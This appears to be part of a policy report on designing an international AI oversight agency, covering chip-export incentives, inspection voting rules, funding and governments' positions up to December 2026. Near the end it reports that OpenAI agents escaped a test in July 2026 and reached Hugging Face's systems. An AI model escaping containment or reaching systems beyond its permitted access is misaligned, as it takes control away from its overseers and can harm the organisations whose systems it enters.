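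Brundage, who supports the idea of an "IAEA for AI", warns against expecting it to prevent crises by itself. He thinks such a body needs access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality, but the IAEA's own access and reputation did not prevent the war with Iran. An agency could not tell governments how to respond to a country that rejected the rules, or to a danger that the rules did not cover. Such gaps are likely if countries can agree only on the most extreme risks.

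He still sees a benefit in common minimum standards. If auditors confirmed that everyone with a great deal of computing power was meeting them, no developer would have to abandon caution to keep up. This would be true under any of the three arrangements, as long as rivals believed the auditors.

### What would make countries join and stay

The obvious reward for compliance is access to chips. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on American export controls. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identity, inspectors would audit chips at random, and only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import advanced chips. This would give the many countries that make no advanced chips a strong incentive to comply.

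Chips are a weaker incentive for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also thought China was probably many years behind. If so, chips are still worth offering, but the offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve. Chips would not attract the United States, which would join mainly to learn what China was doing and to keep its foreign markets.

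China might also distrust the offer. Belfield combines the chip agreement with a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, and leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase. Beijing could see this as a plan to secure the American lead before negotiating.

Members could instead share the benefits of AI, such as access to advanced models and computing power, but they would want some guarantee that the supply would last. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A country that had accepted inspections in return for those models would suddenly have lost access to them. Shared computing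 centres in several member countries would be a more reliable benefit, although Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory, while Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for making chips. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr instead propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, along with EU members, admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers meet common safety requirements.

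Both plans depend on those countries acting together even if the United States threatened them with tariffs. Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most advanced chips but is not a member of the United Nations. A UN agency would have to make a special arrangement, as the IAEA has done to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. A body like the FATF could be more flexible, and one of the FATF's regional partner groups already admits Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei".

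Access to chips may not be enough to keep a country in the agreement, because the chips it already has will keep working after it leaves. A country could import 100,000 reference chips as a member, withdraw, and use them to perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The agreement should therefore require countries that withdraw to keep accepting inspections of the chips they acquired under it, and should provide for new chips to be delivered gradually. A country that left would fall behind within years as its chips went out of date, but perhaps not soon enough to deter it from leaving.

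### When the most powerful members are the ones inspected

The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to the Bulgarian summary of Trager's article. A treaty between them would cover most of that power but leave out up to 4 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier chips. Completing a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days takes 3,200 chips, less than a thousandth of that number. Trager prefers a wider group, partly because other countries control essential supplies and could press both powers to join.

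He would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting either from the rules. Either country could then block a decision against itself. The IAEA's Board has a milder version of this problem. Some of its 35 seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but it usually decides by majority, so a powerful country can lose a vote.

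Referring a case to the UN Security Council would not help, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions, including those against themselves. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from voting on its own dispute only when the vote concerns peaceful settlement, not enforcement.

A better design would let the first steps go ahead without a vote in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An AI agreement could use the same rule for visits and require the agency's staff to send their technical findings to every member country. The board would then decide only on penalties, and any country could stop its own exports without waiting for the board.

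China or the United States could still refuse to admit inspectors, but under the rule it would have to refuse openly and could not use a procedural vote to block the inspection.

Governments can also influence an agency through its funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI agency might depend on the United States and China for an even larger share. Either could weaken an investigation by paying late. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance or by funding the agency through a tax on chip sales. A 0.1% tax on Nvidia's $102.2 billion of data-centre computing revenue in fiscal 2025 would have raised about $102 million.

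### Where governments stood in early December 2026

The most direct official support for an agency came on 22 September, when the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory tests before a model's release, and they ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed.

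The United States and China were also dealing with each other directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, that would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, covered a speech in which Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

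The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

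On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen, Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he wants a private understanding with China and no international body, which would favour mutual inspection over an agency. But nothing announced by then would let either side check the other, because an incident channel carries only what each side chooses to report.

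Chinese officials speak more warmly of global governance but are suspicious of American calls to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing the development of frontier AI while tightening export controls. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a commentary in The Brussels Times, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, and argues that a slowdown would freeze the race while the United States was ahead. China also has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July.

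Export controls were still causing friction in November. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar He Weiwen called for concrete American steps to undo the damage. The United States could offer to ease the restrictions as part of a future agreement, but for now they make one harder to negotiate.

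Russia's part was smaller. Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in November and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

In the United States, the main development was a voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed at the White House in late September. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which also promises a timetable for technical controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditor could become useful to a national regulator, but the companies it checks will pay it, and China has no access to its findings.

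The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess evidence about the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The panel's reports could help governments agree on which risks need rules, but it cannot check whether anyone follows them, and the UN has no inspectors to do so.

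The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement.
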